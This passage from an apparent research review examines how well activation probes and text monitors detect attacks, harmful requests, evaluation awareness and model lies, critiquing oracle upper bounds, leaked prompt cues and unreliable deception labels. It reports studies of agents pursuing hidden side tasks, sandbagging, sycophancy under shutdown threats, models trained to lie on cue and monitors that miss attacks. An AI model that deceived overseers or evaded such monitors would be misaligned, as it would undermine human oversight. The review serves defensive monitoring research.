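| DeepSeek-chat | 98% | 75% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97% | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27% | 6% |

According to Zhang, attacks on the GPT and DeepSeek agents mostly followed one pattern, whereas those on the Gemini agents followed many. The general argument is sound, but the estimated bounds are doubtful. Zhang calculated them only from attacks the monitor had missed. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the seven largest groups contain 54 of the 135 missed attacks, or 40%. Seven rules could therefore catch 40% of them, more than the supposed maximum of 27% for eight rules.

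Zhang also derived new rules from attacks on the Gemini agent itself, and the share caught did not rise. Zhang says this confirms the bound. But a bound of 27% leaves room for a 21-point gain over the original 6%, so something else must have prevented the improvement.

False alarms may be part of the answer. Zhang had to switch off two of the eight original rules because they flagged more than 5% of harmless tasks. In the invented example, if the two disabled rules were those for the 30% and 10% patterns, the remaining six could catch at most 45% of attacks, but a ceiling that ignores false alarms would still be 85%.

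Zhang puts the actual loss at about 20 to 28 points. This estimate is hard to reconcile with the statement that a single pattern made up 96% of attacks on GPT and DeepSeek agents. Switching off the rule for that pattern would eliminate nearly all detections, while switching off any two other rules would lower the detection rate by at most four points. The estimate roughly equals the gap between the bound and the detection rate, and Zhang doesn't report a run with the two rules switched back on.

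### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

The largest shift in this group of studies is in prompt length. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and tested them on very long ones, in which a harmful request accompanied large amounts of ordinary code. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

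| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Learned weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Trained as a weighted average, used with the highest-scoring tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Weighted average in windows of ten tokens, then the highest window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
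| Learned weighted average, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Averaging explains the first failure. Suppose harmful tokens score 9 and ordinary ones score −1. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens with 200 harmful ones, the average is 1. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens with the same 200 harmful ones, the average is −0.998, almost the same as the −1 for a harmless prompt.

Using the highest-scoring tokens avoids the dilution but creates the problem that Gao found with repeated attempts. Every extra token is another chance for a harmless prompt to score high, and the false-positive rate on long prompts rose to 44%. Windows of ten tokens are a compromise, since one odd token is less likely to raise an alarm and a short harmful passage still stands out. The low miss rates also show that the evidence was in the activations, so the plain average's 99.1% miss rate was an extraction failure.

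Training on long prompts worked about as well as the windows but took 22 times the resources of training on short ones. The probe with windows still missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten to disguise them.

Kramár and colleagues deliberately set their thresholds on data that differed from the test data. The ordinary prompts used to set the thresholds contained no coding requests, while those in the short-prompt test were all coding requests. The results are therefore a better guide to deployment than if the thresholds had been tuned on the test set, though real traffic may differ in other ways.

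They also used an oracle to study the choice among training runs. They trained each type of probe 100 times from different random starting points, kept the run that did best on the validation data, and compared it with the run that did best on the test data. Their error measure counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. For the learned weighted average, the chosen run had an error of 3.5% and the best run 1.8%, so better validation data might have led them to a much better probe. For the plain average, the figures were 6.2% and 6.1%, so choosing a different run would have made almost no difference. The 1.8% is probably too optimistic a target, because they picked it as the lowest of 100 test results.

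## Probes that read the evidence in the text

A cue in the text can inflate an oracle upper bound far more than picking the best of many test results does. To collect examples of bad behaviour, researchers often tell a model to misbehave or put it in a situation that invites misbehaviour. The words that do this stay in the prompt and affect the activations, so an oracle probe can score almost perfectly by detecting them, whatever the model did in response.

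### A tag and the belief it creates

In one audit, a researcher trained a probe to detect whether a model believed that someone was monitoring it. The model could tell from a tag in the system prompt (the operator's instructions to the model). The probe's AUROC was 1.00, but it fell to 0.50 when the researcher deleted the tag. Deleting a random stretch of text of the same length barely changed the AUROC.

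The probe may have been tracking the prompt's wording and not the model's belief, as the researcher concluded, but deleting the tag doesn't prove it. If the tag was the model's only evidence of monitoring, deleting it would also have removed the belief, and a perfect belief detector would have dropped to 0.50 too. The result does show that the tag and the belief always occurred together in these data, so the score of 1.00 can't be taken as an upper bound for detecting the belief. A better test would include prompts that reveal the monitoring in other words, and prompts that contain the tag but explain that it means nothing.

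Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, ran a test of this kind on probes for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Such probes usually learn to separate benchmark questions from chat messages. Benchmark questions tend to have a rigid layout, often with lettered options, so a probe can tell them apart by layout. Devbunova therefore added chat messages that another model had rewritten as benchmark questions, and chat-like opening lines from the dialogue benchmark MuTual.

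| Prompts | Purpose | Layout | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual opening lines | Test | Free-form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Chat messages | Ordinary use | Free-form | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewritten chat messages | Ordinary use | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

*Share of prompts that each probe classified as tests, using layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.*

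The standard probe, trained only on benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages, classified prompts by their layout in all four groups. Length can't explain this, because Devbunova had matched the lengths of the training prompts. Tone can't explain it either, because the probe still classified chat messages as ordinary use when they were rewritten in academic prose without the benchmark layout. Checking a probe against simple cues only helps if the checks include the cue it relies on. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compared its probes with classifiers that used prompt length or special tokens, but not with one that used layout.

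The paired probe learned from all four groups, and Devbunova takes its success as evidence that a probe can learn a prompt's purpose once layout no longer reveals it. But each group came from a different source, and the probe was trained and evaluated on prompts from the same four sources. It could have learned to recognise MuTual lines and machine-rewritten questions without representing the idea of a test. The opening line of a dialogue gives a model little reason to suspect a test, so the 100% score looks suspiciously high.

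### Harmful wording without harmful content

Probes for harmful requests have a similar problem. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *False Sense of Security* that such probes classified more than 98% of prompts correctly when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, classified 84% to 100% correctly, usually more than 95%.

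Two methods can reach similar scores in different ways, so this doesn't show that the probes were counting words. In a more direct experiment, GPT-4o replaced the harmful part of each request but kept the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B had correctly classified 99.5% of the original test prompts, but only 20.6% of these harmless rewrites. Its accuracy rose to 96.0% when GPT-4o then rephrased the same harmless requests, so the probe had relied heavily on phrasing typical of the malicious dataset. Single words also affected the results, with probes flagging 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process.

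*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) found the same problem in a probe meant to detect planted instructions in what a computer-using agent sees. The probe separated attacks from clean examples with an AUROC of 0.998, but from a scrambled control with an AUROC of only 0.489. Its average score was higher for the control (0.997) than for the attacks (0.966). It had apparently learned to detect unusual content, whether or not that content was malicious.

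Deception probes may also be detecting falsehood, or talk of deception, instead of an attempt to deceive. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) tested two of the probes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues on honest uses of false statements. The model was openly sarcastic, played a game that called for wrong answers, or recited or translated a deceptive line at the user's request. The probes often raised many false alarms.

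These failures concern particular probes and their training data, so the activations may still contain a better signal. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes identified which capabilities a request would need. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording, they got the relevant property right 79% of the time, versus about 62% for text classifiers based on phrases or sentence embeddings (numerical summaries of a sentence's meaning). So a probe can learn more than surface wording, but a high score on ordinary test data doesn't show that it has.

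### Why activations add no information but can still help

As noted earlier, activations tell an observer with unlimited skill nothing beyond the input that produced them. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* states this as a proposition. Let O be everything an observer can see, including the model's full input, let A = f(O) be the activations that the model computes from it, and let Y be the label. Then

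I(Y; A | O) = 0.

The equation holds because O determines A. Any monitor h on activations is therefore equivalent to a monitor on the text, h(f(O)), which runs the model on O and then applies h to the activations.

The proposition has two conditions. First, O must include everything that went into the activations. A text monitor that can't see the system prompt has less information than a probe on activations that depend on it. Second, the model must be the same throughout. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the same denial from two of their hidden-goal models, one honest and one lying. With the chain of thought removed, the transcripts were structurally identical, but a probe told the two sets of denials apart with an AUROC of 0.995. The extra information came from differences in the models' weights, which a reader of the transcript couldn't see.

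Where both conditions hold, activations can help only by making the evidence easier to use. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give this a precise meaning. They start by choosing a family V of permitted predictors, such as all linear probes. Each predictor f takes an observation x and gives a probability to every label y. The uncertainty that remains for the best predictor in the family is

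H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) over all f in V,

and usable information is how much the observation reduces that uncertainty:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

H_V(Y) is the same quantity for predictors that don't see the observation. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. If V is smaller, usable information can be lower, and computation can then increase it. Encrypted text is the standard example. It contains the same information as the plain text, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but an ordinary reader can use only the plain text. V plays the same role as the set of actions in Alzahrani's definition of a ceiling.

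### Four facts and a linear probe

A longer version of the earlier two-number example shows how computation creates usable information. Suppose a prompt states four independent yes-or-no facts, each equally likely to be true or false, and a case is bad if an odd number of them are true. The text fully determines the label, so the mutual information between them is 1 bit.

A linear probe on the four facts (1 for true, 0 for false) can't use any of the information they carry about the label. Someone who knows three of the facts still has only even odds of guessing the label, because the fourth is equally likely to be true or false. Logistic regression does best by setting every weight to zero and giving every case a probability of 50%. That leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the label, so the usable information is 0.

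The AUROC is again exactly 0.5 for any choice of weights. Reversing all four facts mirrors a case's score around the midpoint of the scale but keeps its label, because four minus an odd number is odd. Bad and harmless cases therefore both have scores spread evenly around the same midpoint, and neither group tends to rank higher. (One threshold does help a little. Flagging a case when at least three facts are true catches half the bad cases and 1 in 8 of the harmless ones, for a balanced accuracy of 69%. An AUROC of 0.5 doesn't rule out a somewhat useful alarm.)

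Now let the network process the facts in three steps:

1. Record 1 if the first two facts differ, and 0 if they match.
2. Compare that result with the third fact in the same way.
3. Compare the new result with the fourth fact.

If the facts are 1, 0, 1 and 1, the three steps give 1, 0 and 1, and the final 1 means that an odd number of the facts are true. The mutual information with the label is 1 bit at every stage, so the network adds no information about the label. The information that a linear probe can use is 0 bits after the first two steps and 1 bit after the third, when the probe's AUROC also reaches 1. It rises because the network has by then computed whether the number of true facts is odd, which the probe couldn't do itself.

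A probe with perfect accuracy at the last step would show that the model had computed the answer, but not that the answer was hidden from readers, because anyone who counted the true facts would also be right every time.

### Testing what the probe learned by itself

A more powerful probe could work out the answer from the four facts alone. Its perfect score at the first step would then reflect the probe's computation, not the network's. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a test for this problem. It studies probes that identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. The control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag and uses that tag wherever the word appears. Grammar doesn't predict random tags, so a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy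 on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural network beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real task, but it learned arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

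A weakness of selectivity is that the control score depends partly on how easily the activations reveal which word they came from, since a probe must identify a word to recall its random tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered a related problem. Its prompting-based probe scored 74.5% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task. This made it look like the least selective probe, although the paper's other evidence suggested otherwise. The paper questions whether a high control score must come from the probe rather than the representations.

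A control with random tags also can't expose a leaked cue. The monitoring probe from the audit would probably have passed this test easily, because the tag was present in the activations and a simple probe could find it without memorising anything. To expose a leaked cue, a control has to preserve the suspected cue and destroy everything else.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) includes a control of this kind. Its probes predict whether copying an activation from a chain of thought into another run will produce the answer. Copying works more often for activations from early in the chain, so a probe could do well just by detecting an activation's position. The control shuffles the labels among activations from the same position, which keeps position as informative as before but removes any other link to the label. The real probes beat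 the control probes by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they learned something beyond position.

The same control would have revealed the problem in the audit. If every prompt with the tag has one label and every prompt without it has the other, shuffling labels within each group changes nothing. The control probe would also score 1.00, so selectivity would be zero. In the sandbagging data, the question bank largely predicts the label. Shuffling labels within each bank would show how much of an oracle probe's score, including the greedy oracle's, depended on anything other than the bank.

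### Adding a probe to a monitor that reads the text

The simplest comparison is with a basic text classifier, which can rule out a test set before anyone interprets a probe's score. *ObserverBench* (2026) describes a set meant to separate unsafe practical help from harmless discussion of the same security topic. A word-frequency classifier and a linear probe both solved it. The researchers dropped the set, noting that more examples with the same word structure would not have fixed it. The replacement study kept the requested action the same and changed only whether the user had authorisation.

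If the text classifier doesn't solve the task, subtracting its score from the probe's can still mislead. Suppose a text monitor catches 80 of 100 bad cases and a probe catches 30, of which 15 are among the 20 that the text monitor missed. The probe looks worse by 50 cases, but together the two catch 95, if combining them adds no false alarms. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, therefore compare a predictor that has both inputs with one that has only the baseline:

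gain = performance(text and activations) − performance(text).

Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim apply this idea to deception probes. They measure how much probe scores improve a monitor that reads the text, and call the improvement the black-to-white performance boost. A black-box monitor sees only text, while a white-box monitor also sees the model's internals. A probe with a high AUROC gives no boost if it only repeats information the text monitor already has.

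Gao made this comparison in three of the settings described earlier:

| Setting | Text only | Activations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests, 5% setting | 38% | 50% | 64% |
| High-stakes requests, 10% setting | 67% | 65% | 74% |
| Refusals, 5% setting | 61% | 72% | 72% |
| Refusals, 10% setting | 74% | 78% | 78% |
| AgentDojo, 5% setting | 5% | 5% | 3% |
| AgentDojo, 10% setting | 58% | 53% | 58% |

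*Share of bad cases caught.*

The largest gain, 26 points on high-stakes requests, has a 95% interval from 15 to 43 points. At the 10% setting, the activations alone caught slightly fewer high-stakes requests than the text monitor. Combining the two caught 8 points more, but the interval for that gain includes zero. Activations added nothing on AgentDojo.

How much a probe adds seems to depend on how well the text monitor can interpret the text. In the high-stakes setting, Gao's text monitor used only word features. In the other two, it also had forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter language model, and the gains from adding a probe were smaller or absent. This is only suggestive because the settings differ in other ways, but it fits McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes tests, where the best language-model monitor caught more cases than the best probe at a low false-positive rate. The 26 points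 measure what activations add to word features, and activations may add much less to a monitor that interprets the text well.

A strong text monitor can also be at a disadvantage if it sees less than the model did. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on agents instructed to carry out a hidden side task during ordinary work. In one of their two sets of tasks, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 and the best text monitor 0.977. The difference was much larger at a false-positive rate of 1%, with thresholds set on the test data. For the agent built on Qwen3.5-397B, a probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the side task began than a text monitor using Kimi K3 did.

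The text monitors weren't given the agent's reasoning or its system prompt, which presumably contained the instructions for the side task. The probe's activations came from a model that had those instructions. This difference can't explain the whole result, because the harmless examples included steps from the same runs before the side task began, and a probe that detected only the instructions would have flagged those too. But a step towards a secret task is easier to recognise if the task is written down. Giving the text monitor the system prompt would show how much of the probe's advantage came from this extra information.

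*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) proposes to hold the text constant and change the computation. One monitor learns from the activations of the original run. Others learn from activations produced by feeding the same text back through the model, for example with different chat formatting or a note that the text is a transcript of an earlier run. If those monitors do just as well, the original activations were useful only because a language model had read the text.

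### When a text cue is fair evidence

An operator who wants to stop cyberattacks may not care whether a probe has detected an intention or a suspicious phrase. If real attackers use the phrase and ordinary users don't, the alarm is right. A probe can also be worth having when it only matches a text monitor, because the model already computes the activations that the probe reads. Gao found that recording these activations caused no detectable delay for single requests and a 0.067% delay for batches of eight. These figures exclude the probe's own computation, which is usually small.

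A probe that relies on a cue in the text works only if that cue also appears in real traffic. Wang and colleagues trained probes on two collections of harmful requests and tested them on a third, HarmBench. With Llama-3.1-8B, the probes recognised 29% of the harmful requests in HarmBench after training on one collection and 7.5% after training on the other. Phrasing that was almost perfect evidence of harm in the training data was nearly useless in HarmBench. An attacker who knew about the cue could also avoid it on purpose.

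A cue that is perfectly reliable in the test data can still make an oracle ceiling misleadingly high. Suppose a deployed probe has an AUROC of 0.70 and an oracle probe trained on the test distribution scores 0.98. If the oracle scores only 0.72 on prompts without a telltale instruction, while the deployed probe still scores 0.70, then almost all of the 0.28 gap comes from the instruction rather than from an extraction failure. A probe trained with a new method that scored 0.84 on the original data would appear to recover half the gap, though it might only have learned to detect words that no real user will write. The size cue in Xu's transcript benchmark inflated an oracle's score in much the same way.

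Deleting every suspicious word creates the opposite error by setting the upper bound too low. If a model writes in its reasoning that it will hide a mistake, that sentence is strong evidence that a deployed monitor could use, but such a filter would remove it along with the experimenter's instructions. Whether to delete a cue depends on whether it would exist without the experiment. An instruction to deceive usually wouldn't, but the model's own admission might. Some cases are less clear, such as an admission that merely repeats the instruction. For those, it helps to report the oracle's score with and without the disputed text, along with a text monitor's score on each version.

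## Perfect labels for lying and how perfect they are

An oracle probe learns from labels, so its score depends on whether the labels are right. People can usually label a request as dangerous by reading it, but to label an answer as a lie they need to know what the model believed. The most reliable labels in this field come from experiments on truth, where labeling doesn't require knowing the model's beliefs.

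### True labels as a ceiling

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones, without using any labels. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a question:

1. Turn each question into two texts, one answering "Yes" and the other "No".
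2. Record the activations for both. Subtract the average over all "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No", so that the answer word itself no longer separates them.
3. Train a probe that gives the two texts probabilities of being true, p₊ and p₋, and minimises

loss = [p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + [min(p₊, p₋)]².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is lower when the probe is more confident. Without it, the probe could get zero loss by giving every text a probability of 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 have a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25.

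For comparison, Burns and colleagues trained an ordinary probe on the correct answers and called it the ceiling. Averaged over five models, its accuracy was 83.7%, compared with 71.2% for CCS and 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers. CCS therefore recovered (71.2 − 67.2) / (83.7 − 67.2) = 24% of the gap between the models' answers and the ceiling. CCS also had some help from an oracle, because it finds a direction but not which end of it means "true", and the researchers used whichever choice was more accurate on the test set.

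In one test, the prompt began with several wrongly answered questions. One model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS on its activations did not fall (82.1% before, 83.8% after). Activations might therefore reveal the truth even when a model's answers are wrong.

### Models trained to be wrong on cue

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this on models they had trained to make mistakes. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained the name Bob. In Bob's arithmetic, the first digit of a sum is one too high, so 23 + 14 = 47. In Bob's geography, a city is in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich, so Sydney is in the north.

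In the main test, the researchers trained a probe on the correct answers to the easiest quarter of the questions in Alice's prompts, then applied it to the hardest quarter in Bob's. This imitates a situation where people can check a model's answers to easy questions but have to rely on a probe for hard ones.

| Probe | Labels it learned from | AUROC on hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | Bob's answers, in Bob's prompts | 0.53 |
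| Best transferred probe | Correct answers to easy questions, in Alice's prompts | 0.79 |
| Oracle in Bob's prompts | Correct answers, in Bob's prompts | 0.862 |
| Ceiling | Correct answers, in Alice's prompts | 0.867 |

*All scores measure how well the probe identifies the truth. The ceiling is for Alice's hard questions and the others are for Bob's.*

The transferred probe recovered 75% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling. Without the step from easy to hard questions, the best method recovered 89%. The oracle in Bob's prompts recovered 98.4%, so the activations still contained nearly all the usable information about the truth when the model answered wrongly. The transferred probe's shortfall was therefore mostly a failure to extract that information.

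The share recovered is meaningless where the floor and ceiling are nearly equal. On questions about who wrote a book, both rounded to 0.64, and the shares for individual methods ranged from −2,380% to 538%.

These labels are reliable because the experimenters wrote both answer keys and chose which name would trigger each one, so they knew when the model would be wrong and what the right answer was.

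### The correct answer and the expected answer

Even with correct labels, it can be unclear what a probe has learned. In Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe trained on them could learn to predict either. Mallen and colleagues recognised this ambiguity and found that, in Bob's prompts, probes on middle layers usually predicted the correct answer, while those on later layers sometimes predicted the model's output.

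*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how much a probe's training data can matter. A model learned a game in which the prompt stated a secret value, 0 or 1, and the model was supposed to tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. A probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true value in conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations.

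With rivals, the expected answer is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe's AUROCs for the two add up to 1. The probe that scored 0.006 for the truth therefore scored 0.994 for the expected answer. Someone who saw only the low score might think the model had stopped representing the truth.

The successful probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled deceptive ones that a real monitor might not have. It may also have been detecting a copy of the value stated in the prompt. When the model had to work out the value by comparing two numbers, a probe trained on both kinds of conversation could still reach 1.000, though only in deeper layers. But none of the models in that version deceived rivals reliably.

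Mallen and colleagues also built anomaly detectors, which learn what activations normally look like and flag departures, and reported an AUROC of 0.95. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) suspected that such detectors were partly responding to the absence of the name Alice. They used 16 names for each of the Alice and Bob roles and tested the detectors on names that weren't in their training data. On all but one dataset, detection got worse or didn't improve, and no detector worked across all models and tasks.

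Other test data may also have been too easy. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) identify three advantages that earlier datasets often had: truth was their most prominent feature, true and false examples were equally common, and every question had a definite answer. No method did reliably well on datasets that lacked one of these advantages. With political statements, for example, most methods detected the speaker's political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy.

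### Why a wrong answer is not yet a lie

A model that answers wrongly whenever it sees the name Bob isn't necessarily lying. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome. To label an answer as strategic deception, researchers must know what the model believes and what it is trying to do. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can yet label enough examples with confidence, for three reasons.

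A model trained to give wrong answers to users with a certain name may be acting on reflex. An opossum that plays dead deceives predators without planning to, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. Smith and colleagues consider the model more like the opossum. By that standard, the Alice and Bob labels identify wrong answers perfectly but don't identify lies.

The model may be playing a role. In one benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to act as a guard who hides a security breach from the US president. It denied the breach but also described its own posture and tone of voice, as if writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The insider-trading tests used for deception probes raise the same doubt, because the model also has to act as a character, a trading bot called Alpha.

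A prompt may also change what the model believes. After Gemini was told that it was Qwen, another company's model, Smith and colleagues found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. If Gemini had come to believe the prompt, its false statements about its identity were honest.

Researchers can often infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because they have a good idea of what it wants. They know much less about what, if anything, a language model wants, and its beliefs change easily with the prompt. In an ordinary conversation, a model's only actions are its statements, so researchers have no separate behaviour to compare them with.

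### Ways around the problem

Smith and colleagues discuss five workarounds, which they consider useful but insufficient:

| Workaround | Advantage | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Label statements the model believes to be false, whatever its intent | Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception | Researchers still need to know the model's beliefs and decide how to treat roleplay |
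| Label from the chain of thought | An explicit plan to deceive is hard to misread | Deception that the model doesn't write down counts as honest |
| Train a known belief into the model | Researchers know which belief they tried to plant | They still have to check that the model holds it |
| Study deception in realistic tasks | A model's actions can contradict its words | There are more possible explanations for its behaviour |
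| Hope that detectors trained on simple cases generalise | This often works in machine learning | Testing it requires confirmed cases of strategic deception |

One researcher who builds lie detectors agrees that progress is slow but is more hopeful, mainly because of the first workaround. For many factual statements, experiments can establish whether a model believes them. If a detector only has to find statements the model believes are false, nobody needs to label the model's intentions. According to *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), many probes presented as deception detectors are in effect already trained on this narrower target. The narrower target leaves out cases where a model misleads people without saying anything false.

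Another objection is that the line between deceiving and playing a deceiver may not make sense for language models, which can take on many characters and may have no single real one. On this view, the important question is whether the model would drop the role if real harm were at stake, which is hard to test without creating a real risk of harm.

Any method of confirming what a model believes also limits which lies enter the test set. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, point out that showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection. Their test models deny a belief that they state in their chain of thought. Indirect evidence supports some of the labels. For example, one model denied knowing the user's gender but used feminine forms when it translated the user's sentence into French. But the researchers kept only cases in which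 the belief appeared in the reasoning, which partly explains why a monitor that reads the reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82.

### Labels that changed on a second look

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic and its fellowship programme, tried to collect lies that models told without special training. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, they asked models a question neutrally and then again under pressure, such as a threat of shutdown. An answer that contradicted the neutral one was a candidate lie. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples in 12 settings, including sandbagging, sycophancy and false explanations.

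GPT-5 then reviewed the candidates with all the available information about the correct answers. About 25% of the labels changed. For self-sycophancy, which is whether a model judges a text differently when the text appears to be its own, 46% of the labels were unstable.

Chance explains many of the changed labels for sycophancy. Suppose a model is unsure and answers "yes" half the time, whatever the user thinks. If the researchers ask it 100 questions twice, and the user favours "yes" the second time, its answer will switch from "no" to "yes" in about 25 cases. A rule that counts every switch towards the user's view as sycophancy will label all 25 as lies, although the user's view had no effect.

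The review didn't establish what the models believed or intended. GPT-5 was instructed to compare statements with the evidence and not to infer intent. It also agreed with a human annotator on only about 80% of a few dozen examples. Hopkins and colleagues write that they find even their best labels difficult to trust.

Asking the model is sometimes no more reliable. Cooney and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which many researchers use as the base for models with planted secrets, yes-or-no questions about hidden goals and behaviours. The unmodified model falsely confessed on 4 of 22 questions about hidden objectives (18%), 3 of 11 about sandbagging (27%), and 17.5% to 20% of those about four other behaviours. For example, it said it had a goal it was not meant to disclose.

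The 18% understates the problem, because "yes" was the honest answer to some of the 22 questions, such as whether the model had been trained to refuse harmful requests. On the questions where "yes" would be a false confession, the rate was at least 25%. If researchers plant a secret in this model and it then confesses, the confession is therefore weak evidence that it learned the secret. Two newer Qwen models falsely confessed on at most 2.5% of the questions about the four other behaviours, so the problem is not universal.

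Cooney and colleagues also rechecked earlier work. In one dataset, models answer questions about hazardous biology and chemistry, and a wrong answer under pressure counts as a lie. A second model disputed the answer key for 13% of the samples labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies. Cooney and colleagues also found an error in how the probe code released by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set the alarm threshold. Correcting it lowered the share of deceptive responses caught on the roleplaying data from 96% to 73.2%, so a detector's reported score can be wrong even with accurate labels.

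### Random errors lower the ceiling

Suppose a share e of the labels is wrong at random and a detector gives the right verdict with probability a. The detector agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect detector has a measured accuracy of 90%. A detector that is right 90% of the time has a measured accuracy of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. In 1,000 cases, it appears to make 180 errors, but 90 of these are correct verdicts with wrong labels. A team that trusted the labels might try to fix all 180, or conclude that the evidence was missing.

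The formula can also be written as

measured accuracy − ½ = (1 − 2e)(a − ½),

so random errors move every score towards 50% by the same proportion. If a baseline, a new method and an oracle have true accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90%, they measure 66%, 74% and 82%. The new method recovers half the gap either way. Random errors in the test labels therefore distort the height of a ceiling but not, on average, the share of the gap recovered.

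Balanced accuracy has a different limit when label errors are more common in one class. If every disputed answer in the hazardous-science dataset meant a wrong label, a perfect detector would match 87% of the honest labels and 66% of the lie labels, for a balanced accuracy of 76.5%.

AUROC has a similar limit. With equal numbers of labelled lies and truths, a perfect lie detector's AUROC is 1 − e. The detectors that Hopkins and colleagues trained reached 0.95 on familiar kinds of lies. If the label errors were random, this would be possible only if at most about 5% of the labels were wrong. Yet GPT-5 and the human annotator disagreed on about 20% of the examples they both labelled. That sample is small and the annotator may have been wrong, but the detectors may also have learned to reproduce GPT-5's mistakes.

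### Shared errors raise it

When the same mistake affects both training and test labels, a probe can learn to repeat the mistake and the test will count it as correct. Suppose a dataset has 500 lies, 400 ordinary honest answers, and 100 sincere answers from a model whose beliefs changed when it took on a role. The labelling rule compares each answer with what the model said when asked neutrally, so it wrongly labels those 100 as lies.

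| Detector | Accuracy on the true labels | Accuracy on the recorded labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect lie detector | 100% | 90% |
| Probe that has learned the labelling rule | 90% | 100% |

As with a leaked cue, testing on held-out examples wouldn't reveal the problem. If the probe were used as the ceiling and a baseline scored 70%, a perfect lie detector would appear to recover only (90 − 70) / (100 − 70) = 67% of the gap.

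Hopkins and colleagues suggest that, in their roleplay data, a detector may have learned to spot a change of context instead of a lie. On new kinds of lies, their detectors' AUROC fell to between 0.70 and 0.75, and training on factual lies did not help with roleplay. Different kinds of lies might also look different inside a model even when every label is correct, so the drop doesn't show how many labels were wrong.

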